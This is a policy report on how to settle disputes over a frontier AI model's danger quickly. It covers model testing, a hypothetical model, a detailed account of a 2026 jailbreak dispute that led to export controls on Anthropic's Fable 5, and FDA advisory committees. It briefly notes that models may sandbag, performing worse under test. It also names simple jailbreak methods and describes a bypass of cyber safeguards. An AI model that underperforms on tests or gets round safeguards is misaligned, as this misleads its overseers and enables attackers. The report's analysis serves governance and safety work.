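# Fast institutions for resolving technical disputes between AI labs and governments

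## What does it take to settle a dispute about a model's danger?

AI developers and governments sometimes disagree about whether a model is dangerous. A government may believe that a model already on sale helps criminals break into computer networks or helps a novice make a biological weapon. The developer may answer that its own tests found no evidence of this, or that the model's safeguards prevent it. Someone then has to establish the facts quickly, because the model may cause harm while experts deliberate, and because a company that has withdrawn a product loses business every day. Institutions that could do this include expert advisory committees, technical offices attached to a legislature, a proposed "science court", and tribunals like those that already settle technical disputes in other fields within days or weeks.

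These disputes concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The cutoff for the frontier is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Some laws instead set a threshold of computing power for training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can now also raise a model's ability by letting it compute for longer each time it answers, which a training threshold misses.

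A model gets its abilities from training rather than from code that programmers write line by line. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numerical settings until the model does well on a vast number of examples, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Engineers can settle part of a dispute about a bridge from its drawings, but no comparable document exists for a model, so the parties have to test it to find out what it can do.

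### How developers and governments test a model

Testers usually start from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how somebody might use the system to do harm. In a cyberattack, for example, the steps might be to find a flaw in a piece of software, turn it into a working attack, and get past the defenders. Testers then check which of these steps the model can perform. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and red-teaming, in which people or other AI systems play the attacker and adapt their attempts to the model.

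OpenAI ran benchmarks of this kind on GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model in September 2026. It switched off the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers and measured how often the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. On one benchmark, ExploitBench, Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. On a harder one, ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol scored 30.3%. Because Astra might have seen some of the older flaws during training, OpenAI also built a new test from flaws that were at most three months old.

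A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability extends beyond what the test can measure. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that red-teaming results depend on who the testers are, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model may use. It has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed worse under test than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. A model may therefore have dangerous abilities that a red team fails to find.

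Developers compare their results with thresholds that they wrote themselves. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks with such thresholds or similar commitments. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, "Critical" describes a model that could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm, and the company promises to halt further development until its safeguards meet a matching standard. Astra's cyber ability met OpenAI's Critical threshold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), and OpenAI released the model in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations. OpenAI may well have judged its safeguards correctly, but it made that judgement itself, using its own threshold and tests it chose.

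Governments run tests too. The United States does so through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and Britain through its AI Security Institute.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and who holds the evidence

A safeguard is anything that stops a user from using a model's dangerous abilities. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. They generally combine several safeguards because each one sometimes fails.

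The same model can be released as two products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos is for organisations that have applied for access and passed a check. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its safeguards blocked everyday users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Whether the model is dangerous depends a great deal on which product a complaint concerns.

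A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards are meant to block. Some are simple. Researchers have bypassed safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense, writing in a language that was rare in the training data, or splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to late 2025, found that the success rate of such attacks was falling but still relatively high. Nearly every model has been jailbroken, so a single jailbreak is weak evidence of danger. It is more useful to know how often the jailbreak works, how much skill it takes, and how much of the dangerous ability it unlocks.

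The developer holds most of the evidence on these points. It knows what data went into training, which safety problems arose and how the model did on internal tests, and it may have stronger models in-house than any outsider has seen. Some of the secrecy is legitimate, because a full description of a safeguard would also show people how to break it. Brundage and colleagues write that when companies let outside assessors in, they typically use one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Governments also have secrets, especially about what attackers are doing, and may be unwilling to share them with a company, so neither side can fully check the other's claims.

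### Three disagreements that sound like one

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a model called Tern. A government laboratory reports that Tern can write working attacks on the controllers that run water-treatment plants. The government wants Tern off the market, but the company says it is safe.

The laboratory and the company may disagree, first, about what Tern can do. Suppose the laboratory used a jailbreak and got working attack code in 6 of 40 attempts, while the company, with every safeguard on, got none in 500. Both results can be correct. To reconcile them, someone has to specify the conditions (which controllers, which safeguards, how many tries, what tools) and run the test again. One working attack is enough to prove that Tern can produce one, but a cleverer tester might still succeed where any number of earlier attempts failed.

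Suppose the rerun confirms the laboratory's result. The company then argues instead that an older model, on sale since the spring, scored 5 out of 40, and that a free online toolkit does the same job. The dispute is now about what specialists call marginal risk, which is how much Tern adds to the means attackers already have. The government replies that the toolkit is useful only to experts, while Tern works for beginners. Evidence could settle this too. For instance, testers could give beginners the same task with Tern, with the older model and with the toolkit alone.

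The choice of baseline matters a great deal. If evaluators compare each model only with its predecessor, each increase in danger may look small even as the total grows. GPT-6 Astra scored 12.1 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, but those two scores do not show how far it outperforms an attacker working without AI.

Finally, suppose the two sides agree that Tern cuts a beginner's work from several months to a week and that no other available tool comes close. They can still disagree about what to do, because the same ability lets water companies find the weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. The government might withdraw Tern, restrict it to vetted customers or leave it alone. Choosing among these is a policy question that no experiment can settle, because the answer depends on how much risk people are willing to bear for how much benefit. The disputes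 about Tern's ability and about what it adds are technical questions, meaning that evidence could answer them, and only these are fit for a panel of experts to decide.

In practice the three disagreements get mixed together. Nuclear power and aviation have explicit numerical limits on acceptable risk, but the safety frameworks of AI companies typically have none. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies often set their tolerance for risk implicitly, through their general policies and practices. Without an agreed number, people can easily mistake an argument about acceptable risk for an argument about facts. A panel that had to answer "Is Tern dangerous?" would be deciding all three disagreements at once. It would do better to ask whether a person with no training in industrial control, using Tern as sold, can produce a working attack within a week, and whether the same person could have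 done so with the tools available a month before Tern's release.

Even that question involves some policy, since somebody chose the week and the beginner. The burden of proof, the duty to convince the decision-maker, also involves policy, because the side that bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In 2025 several developers in effect took on this burden themselves when they added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A government that must prove danger before it acts will lose many cases that it would win, on the same test results, if the company had to prove safety. Whoever sets up the panel ought to decide publicly, in advance, which side bears the burden.

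### Yardsticks for comparing institutions

Speed is the number of days from a complaint to a ruling that an official or a company can act on. Some bodies can also issue an interim measure, a temporary order that holds until the dispute is decided. This may come much sooner, but it does not resolve the disputed facts, so the days it takes are counted separately.

Independence depends on who appoints the judges, who pays them and who can remove them, which a statute or contract usually specifies. Resistance to capture is harder to observe. A body is captured when its judgement bends towards the interests of those it judges, or of those who appoint and fund it, and this can happen even if its founding documents are faultless. Industry can apply pressure through fees, the prospect of later jobs, and granting or withholding access to models. Government can apply pressure through budgets and appointments,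 and in these disputes it is also one of the parties. CAISI, for example, exists to test models, but it belongs to the department that administers most US export controls on commercial technology, so a company fighting an export order has some reason to want a different body to decide the dispute.

It also matters whether a ruling is binding and whether the losing side accepts it. A company that thinks a binding decision was rigged will go to court or comply as narrowly as it can, while advice from a panel that both sides respect may end the argument without legal force. Acceptance is the hardest of these criteria to measure, though appeals and open defiance leave a record.

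### How fast is fast enough?

OpenAI and Anthropic released 14 flagship models between 1 January and 22 September 2026, an average of one every 19 days, according to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. When ten Chinese developers are included, the average interval falls to about six days. On 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within hours of each other, as Nolan reported in *What AI slowdown?* (2026).

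"Flagship" is a loose term, and not every release brings a new danger. A stricter measure is the time between versions of a single product line. The table shows this for two of Anthropic's lines. The Opus dates come from 新智元, and the Fable 5.1 date comes from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

| Model | Release in 2026 | Days since the previous version |
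|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 69 |

A disputed model is therefore likely to have a successor in two to three months. Expert studies take longer. The US National Academies, a private institution that advises on science and public policy, promise balanced panels and independent expert review in *Process*, an outline of how they work. Their studies usually take 12 to 18 months from commissioning to release, according to PolicyRisk, an unofficial reference site. That figure deserves some caution, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, took about as long. Planning began in February 2025, and the report was published a year later, covering evidence published before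 December 2025. Two months after it appeared, Anthropic announced Mythos and called it too dangerous to release, as Willison recounts in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026).

If someone had commissioned a twelve-month study of Fable 5 on the day of its release, the findings would arrive in June 2027. The US government put the model under export controls three days after its release, and the model had two successors within 153 days.

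Slow research into what attackers can do without AI, or into which tests deserve trust, would still be useful because it would apply to many disputes. It would not have to be redone for each model, so a fast panel would only need to answer questions specific to the model in dispute. Even a fast panel may be too late for open-weight models, because anyone can download and keep the weights and the developer cannot recall them. A ruling on these models has to come before release to be useful.

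Fast rulings also become outdated, because developers constantly adjust models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to have explicit conditions of validity and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. A ruling on Tern would therefore have to name the version and safeguards the panel tested and specify which changes would reopen the case.

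## What happened when Washington and Anthropic disagreed in June 2026?

Tern is hypothetical, but the US government and Anthropic had a real dispute of the same kind in June 2026. It concerned Fable 5, the public version of the model that Anthropic also offers to vetted customers as Mythos 5. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department put both products under export controls because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The two sides then negotiated in private for 18 days before the department withdrew the controls.

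### From release to shutdown

Washington and Anthropic already distrusted each other. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", which shut it out of military work, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. There was also friction over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that officials approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One of these was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence,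 was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and approved its release. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, however, sources said the government had clearly warned that this release would be the first test of the president's new executive order on AI.

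That week, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way round Fable 5's cyber safeguards while stress-testing the model, and told Anthropic. During a call about something else on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models. According to Axios, at least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

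The two sides give different accounts of Friday 12 June. In the government's version, officials including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which cites Politico's reporting. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic first denied there was a real issue and refused to do anything. In the company's version, the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without describing it, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Sources close to the company deny that it ever refused to fix a problem.

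Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

### Why the government published no reasons

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, usually because of who might end up with the goods. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has sent these letters fairly regularly to American firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that they often precede broader public restrictions. Because the letter applies to one company and not the whole industry, the department does not make it public and gives its reasons, if at all, only to the recipient.

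This order required Anthropic to apply for a licence before providing either model to any foreign country or foreign person "until further notice" (quoted in News Times, 2026). Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own engineers. The letter took effect immediately, with a threat of criminal and civil penalties. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it shut down both models worldwide.

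The stated risk was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters story that Dawn carried as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lawyers at Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accept that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave this fear a factual basis, but they consider the order's reach unprecedented. The Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use cloud software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded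 the department's powers.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's export-control bureau, testified at a House hearing in July that no interagency review of the letter had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to sign off on an is-informed letter. The law may still have required a review in this case, because Lutnick also relied on a power to control emerging technologies. Four House members from both parties pointed out in a letter to him that the statute attaches an interagency and public notice process to that power. They asked whether the department had followed the process and, if not, what authority it had to skip it. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) lists all their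 questions.

### Eighteen days of talks

On Saturday 13 June David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science advisory council and formerly the administration's AI czar, wrote that the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, and on Monday 15 June they met officials at the Commerce Department, including Cairncross and CAISI researchers. The meetings ended with the controls still in place and neither side persuaded, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026).

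According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. That demand may have been one obstacle, because many specialists say no developer knows how to build such guardrails. By 18 June, Politico was reporting a different deal, in which the two sides would also work out together how to judge whether a future jailbreak was serious.

The government made its first concession on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) quotes the letter. The approved group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic's foreign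 employees could also use the model again. Fable 5 stayed blocked, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users at any time, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. So the government released Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, before Fable 5. This makes sense if its main concern was who was using the model, since it knew the approved partners but could not know Fable's customers.

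On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored access. In return, the company had agreed to actively look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

### What each side said the jailbreak proved

The government's argument rested on Fable's link to Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld in April because of its hacking ability. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises Sacks's account, in which a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating the two models. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated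 as one. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too. A senior White House official also said that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered's retelling of a Politico story.

Another reason for concern was that, before the release, Britain's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that Anthropic disclosed this in its documentation for the model.

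Anthropic replied on the night of the shutdown, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said the jailbreak was narrow, meaning that it unlocked one particular behaviour rather than the model's abilities in general. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor software flaws that were already public, and other available models could find them without a jailbreak. The company said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable, one that would unlock a wide range of attacks, despite thousands of hours of testing by its own staff, two governments and outside firms. It argued that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer, so a standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

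The two sides were mostly arguing about different things. The government was worried about what the bypass might make possible, while Anthropic was describing what it had produced when Amazon used it. A technique that produced only trivial results in one demonstration could produce dangerous ones on a harder target, or could fail there completely. To find out, testers would have had to use the bypass on tasks that Mythos could do and weaker models could not. If anyone ran that test during the 18 days, neither side has published the results.

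### Anthropic's comparison and the new safeguard

Anthropic published more evidence on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company had tested other models on the work described in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's statement of 12 June had not mentioned. Every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

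This is a test of marginal risk, and it is the best public evidence on the dispute. If a small model already on sale could do the same work, those particular outputs gave attackers very little. But Anthropic had a large financial stake in the answer, and it chose the models and ran the tests itself. Its announcement includes no success rates or numbers of attempts, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaker models succeeded every time or once in fifty tries. Matching the outputs in one report also doesn't establish that the bypass would have been harmless elsewhere.

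Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but its announcement gives no figure for variations an attacker might try next. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. It did not say how many more, so nobody outside the company can weigh the benefit of the change against the inconvenience to customers.

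When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If so, the classifier stopped attackers from getting this kind of help from Fable but did little to stop them from getting it elsewhere. Anthropic called the disputed behaviour routine defensive work and said it was blocking it anyway, so the classifier looks more like a concession than a fix. Officials who believed the bypass led to something worse would naturally see it as a fix.

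CAISI's judgement could have helped decide between these readings. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers held that view of the old safeguards, the case for pulling the model is weaker. But the public has only Anthropic's account of their view, without the tests behind it, and very strong safeguards can still have one serious hole.

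Many security specialists sided with the company. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. It had more than 80 signatures on 14 June and nearly 150 two days later, when Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported on it. Stamos said that Amazon's findings did not appear to be unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. She thought no fix could block such questions without making the model less useful to defenders. Her opinion carries more weight than the number of signatures because she had read the findings, although Anthropic, a party to the dispute, had shared them with her.

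### Was it political?

Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. Just Security noted the speculation and said the department could end it by publishing guidance on the nature of the threat and whether other models had similar weaknesses. Other models did have weaknesses. CNAS reports that in April, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours. GPT-5.5 was still publicly available in June.

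Sacks wrote that people who linked the controls to earlier disputes were wrong, and a White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was completely unrelated. The administration said it treated Anthropic differently because no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos, so a jailbreak of a weaker model mattered less. That explanation is coherent, and it fits with the complaint having come from Amazon, which had a financial interest in Anthropic's success.

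However, officials gave reasons that had little to do with the jailbreak. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and fixed the problem or paused access. A senior official complained to Fox Business of the company's "recklessness" and of lost trust. Albergotti (2026) reports, in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that the controls were also partly motivated by a suspicion that a China-linked group had got access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised this in its conversations about the jailbreak. These accounts suggest that the company's attitude had a considerable influence on the decision, even though a company's attitude is poor evidence of what its model can do. They don't prove that the government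 acted in bad faith.

OpenAI's experience two weeks later is some evidence that Anthropic had not been singled out. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's partial clearance, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were about 20 partners and that the government had approved them all. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, citing Axios, reports that the Commerce Department agreed to a wider release after further tests. The public release came on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement.

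The delay was shorter than Anthropic's, and much less disruptive because nobody had yet built anything on GPT-5.6. OpenAI also did not publicly dispute the facts with the government. It complied, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The arrangement was formally voluntary, but developers had reason to hesitate before refusing. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the process in the executive order.

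### What was missing

Nobody wrote down the claim in dispute. In his letter, Lutnick cited a general risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but, according to Anthropic, gave no specifics. Officials variously described the problem as a way to access Mythos's abilities, a jailbreak that the company would not patch, and a failure to take security seriously. If the government had made a claim as specific as the question proposed for Tern, Anthropic could have conceded or contested it.

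The two sides did not begin with the same evidence either. On 12 June Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a report that it believed, but did not know, was the basis of the order. The NSA's verification might have strengthened the government's case considerably, but it was not made public. The gap narrowed during the talks, at least for the participants, when both sides reviewed Amazon's report together.

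They also had not agreed on a test in advance. Anthropic compared outputs across models, CAISI examined the safeguards, and the NSA had checked Amazon's findings. Each could succeed without contradicting the others. The House members asked Lutnick which evaluations he had based his decision on, who had run them, and whether the department had tested every model against the same standard.

No neutral party was in a position to rule on the dispute. The Commerce Department issued the order, negotiated over it and decided when to lift it, and its testing centre supplied the technical advice. When a representative at the July hearing pressed Kessler on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. Anthropic brought in an outside researcher who had helped the Defense Department set up a programme that pays people for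 reporting security flaws. Because Anthropic had chosen the reviewer, the administration could easily dismiss them, and according to Axios it cast the researcher as a "radical Democrat".

Finally, the department had no deadline for justifying its order. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down, but the order had no expiry date. An interim order can be reasonable before anyone has established the facts, but the case for one is much stronger when the government must prove its claim soon afterwards or let the order lapse.

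### Did the talks settle the technical question?

The talks settled the conflict in eighteen days. That is quick compared with an expert study, and it was about a fifth of the time that passed before Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. The talks also involved technical work, including the joint review of Amazon's report and CAISI's tests of the safeguards.

The public record does not establish whether the jailbreak was dangerous. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, which implies that the risks had fallen since 12 June. Anthropic maintained on the same day that the technique had never exposed any ability unique to Mythos. The jailbreak may have been dangerous until the new classifier blocked it, or it may have been harmless all along, in which case the classifier was needed only to get the model back. The published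 evidence supports Anthropic's position on the outputs in Amazon's report, but it does not rule out the government's wider fear. Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

Without an answer, neither developers nor officials can use this case as a precedent for the next one. Anthropic has started drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which might eventually help. The title of a law firm's commentary, Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), describes the outcome fairly. In a letter of 3 August published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), five senators asked the administration for a process with notice, a chance to present technical evidence, time limits and an appeal. They also asked how officials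 would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk.

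## How well do expert advisory committees serve a regulator in a hurry?

US government agencies routinely put technical questions to advisory committees, groups of outside experts whose advice they may accept or reject. The executive branch has about 1,000 of these committees, according to GSA's *Updated rule modernizes Federal Advisory Committee Management processes*. A good committee can notify both sides and hear their technical evidence, as the five senators wanted, and sometimes it works fast. It can't offer the appeal the senators also asked for, because it has no power over the agency that consults it.

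### How an agency sets up a committee and calls a meeting

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972 because it worried that advisory committees had multiplied and that too much of their work was hidden. The General Services Administration (GSA) writes the detailed rules. *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration’s Deregulatory Priorities* (2025) shortened them in December.

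An agency head who wants a new committee first consults GSA and writes a justification covering the likely cost, how the agency will select members, and why it cannot get the advice elsewhere. The agency publishes this in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. At least seven days later, it files a charter with Congress and several other bodies, stating the committee's task, its size, the expertise it needs, and the official it reports to. The committee cannot meet until the agency files this charter, which normally expires after two years unless renewed.

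The agency then has to find members. FACA requires a committee to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in relation to its work. A technical committee should include people with relevant qualifications and experience, and the agency should search widely for them and check their financial interests. The agency must also have procedures to keep special interests and the appointing official from improperly influencing the advice. However, that official can remove members at will unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise.

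A designated federal officer, who is a federal employee, calls or approves each meeting, attends all of it and may adjourn it. For most committees this officer also approves the agenda. The agency must announce the meeting in the Federal Register at least seven calendar days ahead. Before December 2025 the minimum was 15 days, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* explains. The agency can give shorter notice if the president invokes national security or the agency head invokes exceptional circumstances, but the published notice must give the reasons.

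Meetings are open by default. Anyone may send the committee a written statement, and may speak if the agency's guidelines permit. The agency head can close all or part of a meeting under an exemption in the Government in the Sunshine Act. The exemptions include classified information and trade secrets, both of which would come up in a dispute about a model. The committee still has to keep minutes of a closed session and publish a summary of its activities at least once a year.

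Committees of the National Academies are largely exempt from these rules, as are groups made up entirely of full-time federal employees, and the Director of National Intelligence can exempt a committee of that office on security grounds. Officials may also ask several outside experts for their individual opinions. They could do this the same afternoon, but nobody could then cite a collective judgement, which is the main reason committees are persuasive.

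The law therefore causes little of the delay. If a suitable standing committee had existed on 12 June 2026, the day of the Fable 5 shutdown, the Commerce Department could have announced a meeting that day and held it on 19 June, 11 days before it lifted its controls. Recruiting members takes much longer. Selecting members for the national vaccine committee used to take about two years, according to a federal court ruling on that committee (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). An agency that starts looking for experts when a dispute breaks out probably won't finish before the disputed model's successor is released.

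### What happens at a drug panel

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, has the best-studied advisory committees in the US government. It has 31 of them, and for drugs it is free to decide whether to convene one and whether to follow its advice, according to RAPS's *FDA's adcomm process needs reform, researchers say*.

A typical meeting lasts a day. The company and the FDA's reviewers each write a briefing document beforehand and present their case at the meeting. The committee questions both sides, listens to patients and other members of the public, and then votes on questions that the FDA has written. Washington and Anthropic never did anything like this in public. Such a meeting puts both sides' evidence in front of the same experts and lets everyone see where the two accounts differ.

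An advisory committee can also be quick. Pfizer and BioNTech asked the FDA to authorise their covid vaccine on 20 November 2020. The FDA's vaccine panel met on 10 December and voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention, and the agency authorised the vaccine the next day. But the panel was reviewing a finished trial with more than 40,000 participants, which had taken months. Experts who met a week after a complaint about an AI model might have only a jailbreak report and a rebuttal to discuss, unless somebody had already run a test that could settle the dispute.

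### How often the FDA follows its panels

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023), by Joseph Daval and colleagues at Harvard, covers all 409 meetings that the FDA's human-drug panels held from 2010 to 2021. The agency's action matched the panel's vote 88% of the time. Agreement was weaker after negative votes, when the FDA declined to approve 67% of the drugs and approved the rest, according to AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*.

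An earlier study of the years 2008 to 2015, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), also found that the FDA and its advisers usually agreed. When they disagreed, the FDA tended to be less willing than its advisers to approve new products. This is in some tension with the 67% figure, though the two studies cover different years and sets of decisions. Neither supports the claim that the agency routinely overrides its advisers to please industry.

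The FDA approved about one new drug a year against a negative committee vote between 2010 and 2021. 3D Communications, a consultancy, separately counted six such approvals from 2017 to 2022, including biological products and medical devices, according to Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*.

The 88% agreement rate doesn't measure the panels' influence, because nobody knows how many decisions would have gone the other way without a panel. The FDA chooses which drugs go to a panel, and its reviewers publish their own analysis before the members vote, so some of the agreement may come from the members following the agency. In other cases, the panel and the agency probably reached the same view because the evidence was clear.

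The FDA has also been asking for less advice. It held 50 drug-panel meetings in 2012 but only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021, and votes on initial approvals fell from 26 in 2012 to 8 in 2021 (Brennan, *No more FDA adcomm votes?*, 2023). It consulted a panel on 55% of the new drugs it approved in 2010 but on only 6% in 2021 (*Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*, 2022). Some of this decline may be sensible, since a panel adds little when the evidence is overwhelming. But an agency with full discretion can also avoid an unwelcome vote by not asking for one, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies.

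### Who pays the panel's members?

Experts on a drug have often worked for the company that makes it. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (2006). At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict, but only 1% of members stood aside. When the researchers recounted the votes without the conflicted members, the results were somewhat less favourable to the drugs under review, but no majority decision changed.

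*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Genevieve Pham-Kanter, 2014) covered a larger sample of nearly 1,400 people who served between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no ties, those with a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour, and those who sat on that company's advisory board and no competitor's had about five times the odds. If a member with no ties had an even chance of voting yes, the advisory board member's chance would be about 83%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

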